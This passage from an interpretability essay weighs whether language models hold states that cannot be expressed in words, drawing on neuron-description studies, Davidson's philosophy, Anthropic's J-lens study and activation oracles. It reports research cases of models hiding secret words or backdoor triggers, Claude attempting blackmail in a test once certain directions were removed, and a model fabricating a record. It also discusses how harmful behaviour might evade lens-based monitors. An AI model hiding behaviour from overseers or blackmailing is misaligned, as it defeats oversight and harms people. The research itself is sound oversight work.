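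The 90 percent is a rough figure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number depends on how much one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single thing. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. The first test set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these expert blocks to zero on every forward pass. This raised the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, so these are the ones that need explaining.

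AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. To test a description, the researchers gave it to a judge model, which had to use it in several ways:

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tell whether the neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text | 95 percent accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, to make up for switching it off | Recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored |
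| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

These tests are less open to the objection of biased sampling because the units came from the model, not from a search for concepts chosen in advance. If a neuron had no pattern that could be stated in words, its description should have failed. A vague or mistaken label would be especially unlikely to produce the third result.

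The 95 percent result on the detection test is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a vague description can score well. Suppose a neuron responded only to deceptive cadences and an agent described it as "music theory". Random passages are rarely about music, so the judge would score very well even though the description missed the actual distinction. Simulation is stricter because the judge has to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly. In that test, 27 percent of the restorable damage remained. This might be because the judge made mistakes, the descriptions were too short, or the agents had no words for something about the neurons.

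The choice of units also matters. Pierucci and colleagues allow a xeno-representation to be spread over many neurons and several layers, so a study of single neurons could miss it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for using neurons as units. It found that a computation involves about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, though some of those neurons may still be impossible for anyone to describe.

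*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The paper interprets these contributions with the J-lens, a tool that relates internal activity to the words it makes more likely. The J-lens works well for finding which words a neuron promotes but poorly for detecting anything the neuron does that words don't capture, so the criticism from biased sampling fully applies to these results.

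It is also uncertain how far Goodfire's results extend. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that what researchers find depends on the prompts they use, and that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on commercial models with unpublished designs. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90 percent of neurons have one main function.

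If that claim holds, length could be the more serious obstacle. Describing 286,000 neurons at twenty words each would take 5.7 million words for a single token. Most of those descriptions would be irrelevant to any particular question about the model, and someone might find a good summary. Still, even if every part of a model can be described and it holds no concepts that humans lack, it could do something that no readable text explains.

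### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Philosophers have long argued about whether some concepts are beyond human reach. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that the idea makes sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of concepts through which people understand the world, with two schemes differing when neither translates into the other. Davidson therefore treats a scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that translate into one another. To identify a wholly alien scheme, people would need a reason to call something a language even though they couldn't translate any of it.

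One proposed reason is that its sentences fit reality, or fit the speakers' experience. According to Davidson, this comes to no more than saying that most of the sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable", and he argues that nobody understands truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. For every sentence s of a language, an adequate theory must imply a statement of the form

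s is true if and only if p

where p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If a sentence has no translation, nothing can go in the place of p, and the claim that the sentence is true has no content that anyone could state.

An intermediary would not help. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which no English speaker can. English speakers would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and their only evidence would be their own translation of what the Saturnians said about it. If that translation led to the claim that Plutonian was a language that could not be translated into English, they would have some reason to suspect they had mistranslated the Saturnian.

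These points concern languages that nobody could translate at all. For languages that translate only in part, Davidson starts from the fact that interpreters cannot work out what speakers mean without assuming a good deal about what they believe. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, and calls it a yawl, a slightly different type, the friend probably uses the word differently. But an interpreter reaches that conclusion by assuming that the friend sees the boat correctly. With a complete stranger, an interpreter has to begin by assuming agreement on most things. An interpreter who succeeds will therefore find many shared beliefs, and one who fails completely will have no grounds for attributing concepts to the speaker at all. Neither could conclude that the speaker's concepts were radically different.

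This leaves room for small differences. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, provided that enough of the rest translates for people to make sense of the gap. X would be a gap of this kind, since Pierucci and colleagues expect a large H around it. Models also write fluent English, which gives researchers a far better start than Davidson's interpreter has with a stranger. So his case against radically different concepts gives no reason to think that X is empty. His conclusion is also disputed. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if no language is untranslatable.

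Davidson's argument about smaller differences is more awkward for Pierucci and colleagues. He holds that when others seem to think differently, no evidence can settle whether the difference lies in their concepts or in their beliefs. He concludes that partial failures of translation, like total ones, give no clear meaning to the idea of different conceptual schemes. Suppose the imaginary feature responds to most violated expectations, misses some, and also responds to a few passages that contain none. Its activations would be the same whether it expressed an exact concept that people lack and applied it perfectly, or expressed "expectation violation" and sometimes misapplied it.

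### Nagel's reply, and the child at the chessboard

Thomas Nagel rejects Davidson's position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), as Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel takes Davidson to hold that whatever exists must be conceivable to people, if not now then after they learn more. He regards this as a form of idealism because it makes what exists depend on human minds. He asks readers to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine for life. Such people could never grasp many truths that others can, for example in mathematics. Beings might likewise exist whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs, and they might understand things that no human ever could. People can still say that such things may exist, because the general concept of existence applies to more than the particular kinds of things they can describe.

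The analogy makes the possibility vivid, but Edward points out that it does little more than explain why the view is intuitive. It doesn't answer the argument from Tarski about truth and translation that led Davidson to depart from intuition.

Edward then offers a better example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game and asks why one player resigned. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board, but the child can't follow and never will in a position this complicated. The explanation contains no unfamiliar concept, since the child knows what kings and moves are. Edward uses the case to defend Davidson, who can consistently say that our language can express every truth and that we would not understand some of the sentences that express it.

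For interpretability, a state remains inexpressible if an accurate description of it is beyond every reader. This defense concedes that such descriptions are possible, so there could be a principled limit even if Davidson is entirely right. The limit would not require missing concepts either, since a structure built from familiar ones could be too intricate to follow, like the neurons described in twenty words each. Neither Nagel nor Edward provides evidence that current models have states so far beyond human readers.

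### Whether experiments supply the missing evidence

Davidson's interpreter works from what speakers say and which sentences they hold true. Researchers studying a language model have much more to work with, because they know the exact text that produced an activation and can run it again with only that activation changed. If a feature consistently responds to the same unusual collection of texts, and suppressing it always changes the output in the same way, researchers can establish, before translating anything, that the model distinguishes those texts from others.

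Listing the causes and effects of a model's internal state is not enough to show that the model has a concept. A thermostat distinguishes warm rooms from cold ones, but few people would say it has concepts. Anyone who treats a state as representing something assumes that it can be wrong, and a list of causes and effects doesn't establish what would count as a mistake.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask what gives the states of an AI system their content. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but the same program trained on different data might have predicted political affiliation. She then asks what the output of one neuron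 in the middle of the network means. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own, and that only the network as a whole gives the bank any information.

Cappelen and Dever defend a form of externalism, the view that what a state means depends partly on its connections to things outside the system, such as the causes that shaped it. SmartCredit's developers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors, and that history helps explain why a score of 550 is about credit. Existing externalist theories rely on features that only human speakers have, so Cappelen and Dever propose generalizing the theories to fit machines.

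If some version of this view is right, the history of a state inside a model determines what the state is about, whether or not people have a word for it. The state could then have content that nobody has translated, and experiments could be evidence of an unfamiliar concept. That would give Pierucci and colleagues much of what they need to argue against Davidson. Researchers could also look for the content in the causes that shaped the state, which for a model trained on text are mostly patterns in documents that people wrote and can read. A pattern might still be too complicated for people to understand.

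Experiments may also help to distinguish an exact but unfamiliar concept from a familiar one applied with mistakes. Researchers could replace a feature's real activations with the ones its English label predicts, then measure how well the model predicts text. If the real activations differed from the label only by mistake, replacing them should not make the model's predictions worse. If the predictions did get worse, the differences were probably useful to the model, although later layers might simply have adapted to the mistakes. The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues is similar, and researchers could start with the 27 percent that it failed to recover. Longer and more careful descriptions would presumably reduce that figure for most neurons. If they stopped helping for some neuron well short of full recovery, that neuron would be a much better candidate for X than any example so far.

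## What models cannot report about themselves

Researchers can also ask a language model about its own internal states, but it often can't describe them. This suggests an argument for a limit on language-based interpretability that doesn't depend on alien concepts. The model holds the information and writes fluent English, so if it can't put the information into words, perhaps no words can express it. The best evidence on how much of its own processing a model can't report comes from a study of Claude that Anthropic published in July 2026.

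### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that put a model in a position to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap later applied to single neurons. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For a small change, the shift is roughly a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, multiplied by the change. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged them over passages and positions:

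J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

In any one passage, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to that passage. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many contexts. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

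Each token also has its own direction in activation space, its J-lens vector, which is the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that a short sum of these can produce:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The limit on k is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so without the limit the J-lens vectors could rebuild practically any activation. The figure of 25 is an estimate of how many J-lens vectors are active at once. Beyond 25, adding another J-lens vector typically improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction did. The J-space component of an activation is the vector in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

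The J-space component accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations at every layer measured. According to the explainer *J-Space* (2026), this does not mean the component takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and variance does not convert directly into an amount of information.

### What a model's reports depend on

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the part of the activation along the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount along the "Rugby" vector, the model said it had thought of rugby.

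They then built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. Yet swapping one concept for another along this component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs on 59 percent of trials, compared with 88 percent for the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping along the remainder, scaled to the same size, had a success rate of 5 percent. This fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, which prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space, so even the remainder's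 small effect was indirect.

Part of this result follows from the way the lens works. A J-lens vector is a direction that tends to make its word more likely, so removing the strongest of these vectors should leave a remainder that does little to produce the word. The experiments on reasoning are less open to this objection because they measure a different word from the one swapped. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the legs question changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the J-space component of that step changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the J-space was held fixed. So the J-space component matters for some kinds of thinking as well as for naming things.

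### Processing that bypasses the J-space

The same study has several examples of a model using information that its J-space does not supply. In one, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

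The length of a line gave an even clearer separation. Models that continue text with fixed-width lines must track how many characters they have used. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. With the edit, it answered 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from F to S.

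Grammatical tense behaves in much the same way. When the model had to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear while the model read the same story after being asked when the events took place. In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect tense and removed the probe's J-space component. A sentence in the past tense moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the lens but hardly moved the probe.

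To see what a model can still do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice questions and judgments of sentiment and grammar barely changed. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

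These experiments support the claim that most processing bypasses the J-space, but they are weaker evidence that the model cannot report what that processing represents, since it could state the language, the line length and the tense when asked. The edits do reveal a more limited failure, in which the model's reports do not match its behavior, at least when researchers intervene. After an edit, the model gave a line's length as 65 but broke its lines as before, so it was not basing its answer on the count that controls its line breaks.

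### How definite the boundary is

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from the neuroscience of consciousness. In this theory, specialized processes do most of the brain's work separately, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Claude's wiring partly fits the comparison. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than do so for ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. The researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

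Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory the study draws on, call the discovery a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but question how closely it matches the brain. Some of the differences they list, such as Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of events, have little to do with interpretability. Others affect whether there is a definite line between what a model can report and what it can't.

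In the brain, a piece of information enters the workspace completely or not at all, a process called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the study had not shown this for the J-space, and Anthropic's researchers added an experiment while the commentary was in progress. They gave the model inputs that blended the names of two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, activations mostly settled on one country or the other. This is a good partial answer, but the part of the activation outside the J-space also settled, only somewhat later and less sharply. Settling suddenly on one interpretation therefore doesn't distinguish what a model can report from the rest of its activations.

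Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. But many of the 25 are aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two at any single layer. The brain theory also predicts specialized workspace cells, whereas J-space directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so nobody can isolate the unreportable part of a model by picking out certain neurons. And a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain, although Dehaene and Naccache accept that its successive layers, and the text it writes and then reads back, may partly make up for this.

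### Concepts longer than one token

The lens also has a restricted vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A model may be able to talk about photosynthesis even though most of its representation of the concept falls outside the J-space as the study defines it, so some of what lies outside could still be reportable. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the main limitations. They also point out that the lens gives an unordered collection of concepts. It may show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it does not show how the model relates them.

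The J-lens has two extensions. For each of about 12,700 words, the template lens averages the activations that occur just before a model would say the word, and uses these averages to build a vector for the whole word. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The oracle lens uses trained models to propose whole phrases. At one point in the blackmail test, it produced "expose his affair and" where the J-lens showed only "black". The oracle lens explained 31 percent of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal variance. That figure isn't comparable with the 10 percent for the J-space, but it gives some reason to think the reportable share depends on the lens.

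*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents the Concept Lens, which needs no fixed list or extra trained models. It takes the leading tokens from an existing lens as clues and has the model under study complete them in context. If "black" ranks high, for example, the model might complete it as "black hole". The method then places each candidate in a standard prompt, derives a vector for it from the model's activations, and measures how well this matches the original activation. In an August 2026 test on 2,400 incomplete statements and five open models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6 percent of statements with clues from the J-lens and 54.5 percent with clues from a related tool called the R-lens, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens.

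Most of the failures seem to come from the search for candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of statements, depending on the model and the lens. In those cases the activation matched an ordinary English phrase that the method had failed to propose. The unreportable part of an activation therefore looks smaller, though the test used only concepts that already had names.

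### Probes that do better than the model's answers

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) examines what a user's request demands of an AI system, comparing what researchers can read from a model's activations with what the model answers when asked. The researchers labeled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond looking something up, and whether it changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" meets only the first condition. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the labels from activations at the end of each request, before the model had written anything. They also gave the model the definitions and four examples and asked it for the labels.

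On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the model's own answers. The probes were right and the model was wrong in 29.6 percent of cases, while the reverse happened in 3.6 percent. Three other open models of similar size had gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which learned from 1,600 labeled requests, while the prompt contained only four. Some of the labels also depend on conventions that examples would help to teach. For instance, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly intends to book one. A classifier that received the same training but saw only the text of the requests reached 86.0 percent. So about 18 of the 26 points by which Llama trailed the probes could reflect the difference in training rather than access to internal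 states. Activations do seem to contain extra information, since on requests with misleading wording the probes scored 60.5 percent and the text classifiers less than 39. Choo and colleagues say their results do not rule out that the models could express the labels under other prompts or training.

The gap is real under these conditions, but the missing information is easy to express, since the researchers defined all three labels in English before training any probes.

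### Whether models introspect at all

The argument from unreportable states assumes that a model can examine some of its internal states but not others. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that anyone has established that models can examine their states at all. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model needs privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It also needs a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of its representations. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long would often be right, but it would not be introspecting in this sense.

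Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input could predict labels derived from a model's activations as well as the model itself could. Other researchers had taken models' success at this task as a sign of introspection. When Singh and colleagues instead used labels based on an arbitrary direction in activation space, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Models cannot in practice report that direction, even though a researcher can measure it exactly. But it was chosen to be arbitrary, so it resembles the coin-toss collections in the argument from counting more than anything the model uses.

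Another line of research tests whether models can detect when researchers add a concept's vector to their activations. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two of the models that could detect real injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to make this distinction.

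Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the injection test with J-lens vectors. When they injected "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 read the question, the model named lightning as the injected thought and did not produce the word earlier in its response. Most of the hundred concepts they tried gave the same result. This rules out the possibility that the vector pushes the model toward the word indiscriminately, but the objection about second-order representation still applies. The vector makes "lightning" more likely whenever the context calls for a word like it, and a question about an injected thought does call for one.

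If the skeptics are right that models cannot examine their own internal states, it is harder to infer a limit on language-based interpretability from failed self-reports. Such models would fail to report many of their states even if those states were easy to describe.

### From unreportable to inexpressible

A model's inability to report a state doesn't show that the state is inexpressible, because the model is often not the best source on its own processing. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic on how a model adds two numbers, which found that the model's account of its method has little to do with how it got the answer. The researchers had traced the real method and could describe it in plain English: one part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. They could run the model on many sums and change one component at a time,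 which the model could not do for itself.

Something similar may explain why a backdoored model like the one in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example can't state its trigger. Training has to connect the trigger to the hidden behavior, but it doesn't have to connect either one to answers to questions about triggers. If the model's response to the trigger became automatic, it might bypass the J-space, as the line count does.

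About 93 percent of the variance in the concept vectors lies outside the J-space, but this is no better as evidence of a limit on language-based interpretability. The vectors stand for things that are easy to name, such as sports, countries and animals. Similarly, the model used tense without its name entering the J-space, and any grammar book explains tense. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at sparse autoencoder features that align poorly with the J-space, including features for the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. People rarely talk about such things but can describe them in a few words, so a state that a model cannot report can still be expressible in language.

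This reply refutes the general inference but leaves open whether some particular states are inexpressible. Naming a vector's concept doesn't describe everything in the vector. The rest of the "soccer" vector might contain facts about the game, details of grammar, or distinctions that nobody could explain. Researchers also chose to study tense, language and line length because they already had names for them, so these cases come from the same biased search as most findings in interpretability. At some positions, the lens returns words that Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of. They don't know whether these words are noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content they fail to recognize.

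In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space. When the researchers removed these and similar directions, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none, so the lens had exposed representations that affected the model's behavior. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become so well practiced that it no longer passes through the J-space. Neither the lens nor the model's own reports would then reveal it to overseers. An explainer that reads the whole activation might still describe it, unless the explainer shares the model's blind spots. Some activation oracles seem to, since they miss concepts that a linear probe can find.

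## The reply that current explainers are at fault

When a probe finds a concept that an explainer misses, the information was there to report, and a better explainer might have reported it. Someone who doubts that there is a limit in principle can argue that most information that seems unverbalizable is information that current explainers fail to report. The best evidence for this is that researchers have often recovered missing information by retraining an explainer, giving it different activations, or changing how they elicit its answers.

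### Oracles that learned to leave out a word

Bersia and Gaintseva provide the clearest example with their Taboo models, copies of Qwen3-8B that each hide one of five words. Oracles trained on one copy's activations were much worse at naming that copy's word than an ordinary oracle trained on the original model. The effect was clearest for copies that were trained only on the game and gave hints. Every oracle did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

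The failing oracles could still read other words. When the researchers hid both "leaf" and "moon" in one model, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Synonyms explain only some of the failures. When a judge also accepted close associates, such as "banner" for "flag", the failing oracles' success rate rose from 35 to 51 percent, far below the ordinary oracle's 99 percent.

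Tests of the oracles' internal activations showed that the word reached the oracles but was lost before they answered. The researchers trained linear probes on activations near the oracles' last layer. When the Taboo models were giving hints, the probes identified the right word out of five about 93 percent of the time, almost the same as for the ordinary oracle. The researchers then applied the oracle's final output step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary, to those activations. For a model hiding "leaf", that word had a median rank of 3 in the ordinary oracle and 8,788 in the oracle trained on "leaf". The fall in rank began around the middle layers and grew toward the output. Finally, the researchers undid the oracle's fine-tuning a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 of 36 restored the word's probability the most, while undoing it in the early layers did not help.

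The probes were trained and tested on examples from the same Taboo models, so a probe could have learned to recognize each model by some trait other than its word. The layer experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the probability of the word itself. But the study used one base model and five common nouns, and the researchers created the blind spot themselves. The study therefore shows that an explainer can miss an easily expressible concept, but not how often that happens.

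Ordinary oracles also hold more information than they write down. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that hid one of twenty words. They first let each oracle answer freely, then had it score all twenty words and took the one with the highest probability. Scoring raised accuracy for every oracle. The largest gain was from 22 to 59 percent and the smallest from 43 to 55 percent, where random guessing would get 5 percent. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the twenty words. The oracles had written "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and in a third to a half of these cases the hidden word still scored highest on the list.

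NLAs have a similar shortfall. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a small language model trained to preserve words from its context in its activations in an easily decoded form. When a verbalizer named words from the context, it was right 44 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the training run and the reconstructor. A probe adjusted to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer was right about 80 percent of the time. The paper calls this gap "a property of generation, not of storage".

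### Better inputs and better rewards

Bazzani and Mossing tested how much they could improve an NLA by modifying it. In their tests of latent knowledge, Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language better from NLA explanations than from the document itself. The researchers had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They sampled eight explanations for each activation, so some of the explanations' advantage may have come from combining many guesses. In any case, these attributes are not hard to put into words.

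The standard NLA for Qwen3-8B reads one activation from layer 24. For six secret words, including "snow" and "ship", it named the word more often when the researchers gave it an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24. Reading only layer 24 would therefore have underestimated what the NLA could put into words. A new version that read 28 layers at once did better on these six words, and about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a summary of the activations at earlier positions improved the results for books but made little difference elsewhere. The choice of layer also mattered for one of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles, which was 41 percent accurate with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6 percent accurate with activations from halfway.

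The choice of token matters as much. Explanations mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, so averaging activations over a longer stretch of text made the word harder to recover. In a test of fabrication, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing record. Explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records", and averaging over the passage made the invention easier to detect. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations named a secret word at only 14 to 27 percent of positions. A researcher who read one of the other positions could easily conclude that the NLA could not express the word.

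Bazzani and Mossing also changed the reward by having a judge model check the explanations' claims. Using the judge for the last 50 rounds of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Using the judge throughout training, however, made the explanations vague. For an announcement about a university's Korean language program, the ordinary NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge from the start produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The reward caused this vagueness, which could be mistaken for a limit of language.

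Better training data helps oracles in the same way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaced one of the original training datasets with questions about how a model's written reasoning would continue. This change alone raised the oracle's chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310. The gain is modest, but it came without any change to the model under study.

### Absent, unrewarded or not yet learned

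Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply in the first hundred rounds of NLA training. After that, some kept rising, some stayed flat and some fell. Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for why useful information might not appear in the text.

The information may be absent from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing suspect this in two cases. The first is the blogger's age, which even Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from the text much less accurately than the other two attributes. The second is a test of whether a hint had influenced Qwen's answer. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell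 from NLA explanations which mistakes the square had caused. Neither longer training nor any of the changes to the NLA improved the result. An activation records what happened when the model read one prompt, and it may contain little about what the model would have done with another.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied this problem with behavior that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search a model's responses for surprising behavior, then edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", saying it returned values from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

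The researchers then had another AI model predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. This predictor had the transcript and could make up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' outputs almost always described both the behavior and the feature that the edit changed. But for edits that did change the behavior, the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

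Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the causal relation is missing from the activations or whether the tools fail to extract it. If it is missing, researchers may need to examine the model's weights or trace its circuits, the connected parts that carry out a computation. Neither possibility suggests that the relation can't be put into words. "Gemma was misled by the parameter names" is a good explanation, and the researchers found it by editing prompts.

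Another possibility is that the information is present but training doesn't reward the NLA for mentioning it. Bazzani and Mossing propose this explanation for the scores that fell while reconstruction improved, such as the score for naming mathematical methods. In that test, Qwen had to answer 4,913 competition problems without writing any steps. The NLA then explained the activation from just before the answer, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula".

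This test can make an NLA look better than it is. If the verbalizer can recover the problem and the answer from the activation, it can describe a method that connects them, whether or not Qwen used it. Problems that Qwen gets wrong would be a stricter test, because the explanation would have to identify the particular mistake.

Finally, training may already reward reporting the information, even though the NLA hasn't yet learned to do it. Scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the training, so more of the same training might help. A more direct reward can help too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a copy that was hiding a word, and had an NLA describe the difference. They then trained the NLA further on six words, with a bonus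 whenever it named the hidden word, and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. For Gemma-3-12B it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent, and the NLA still failed to recover words it had almost never named before. But Gemma's training data was much more limited, because it included only one token position, where the activation is the same for every prompt.

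### Training models to explain their own computations

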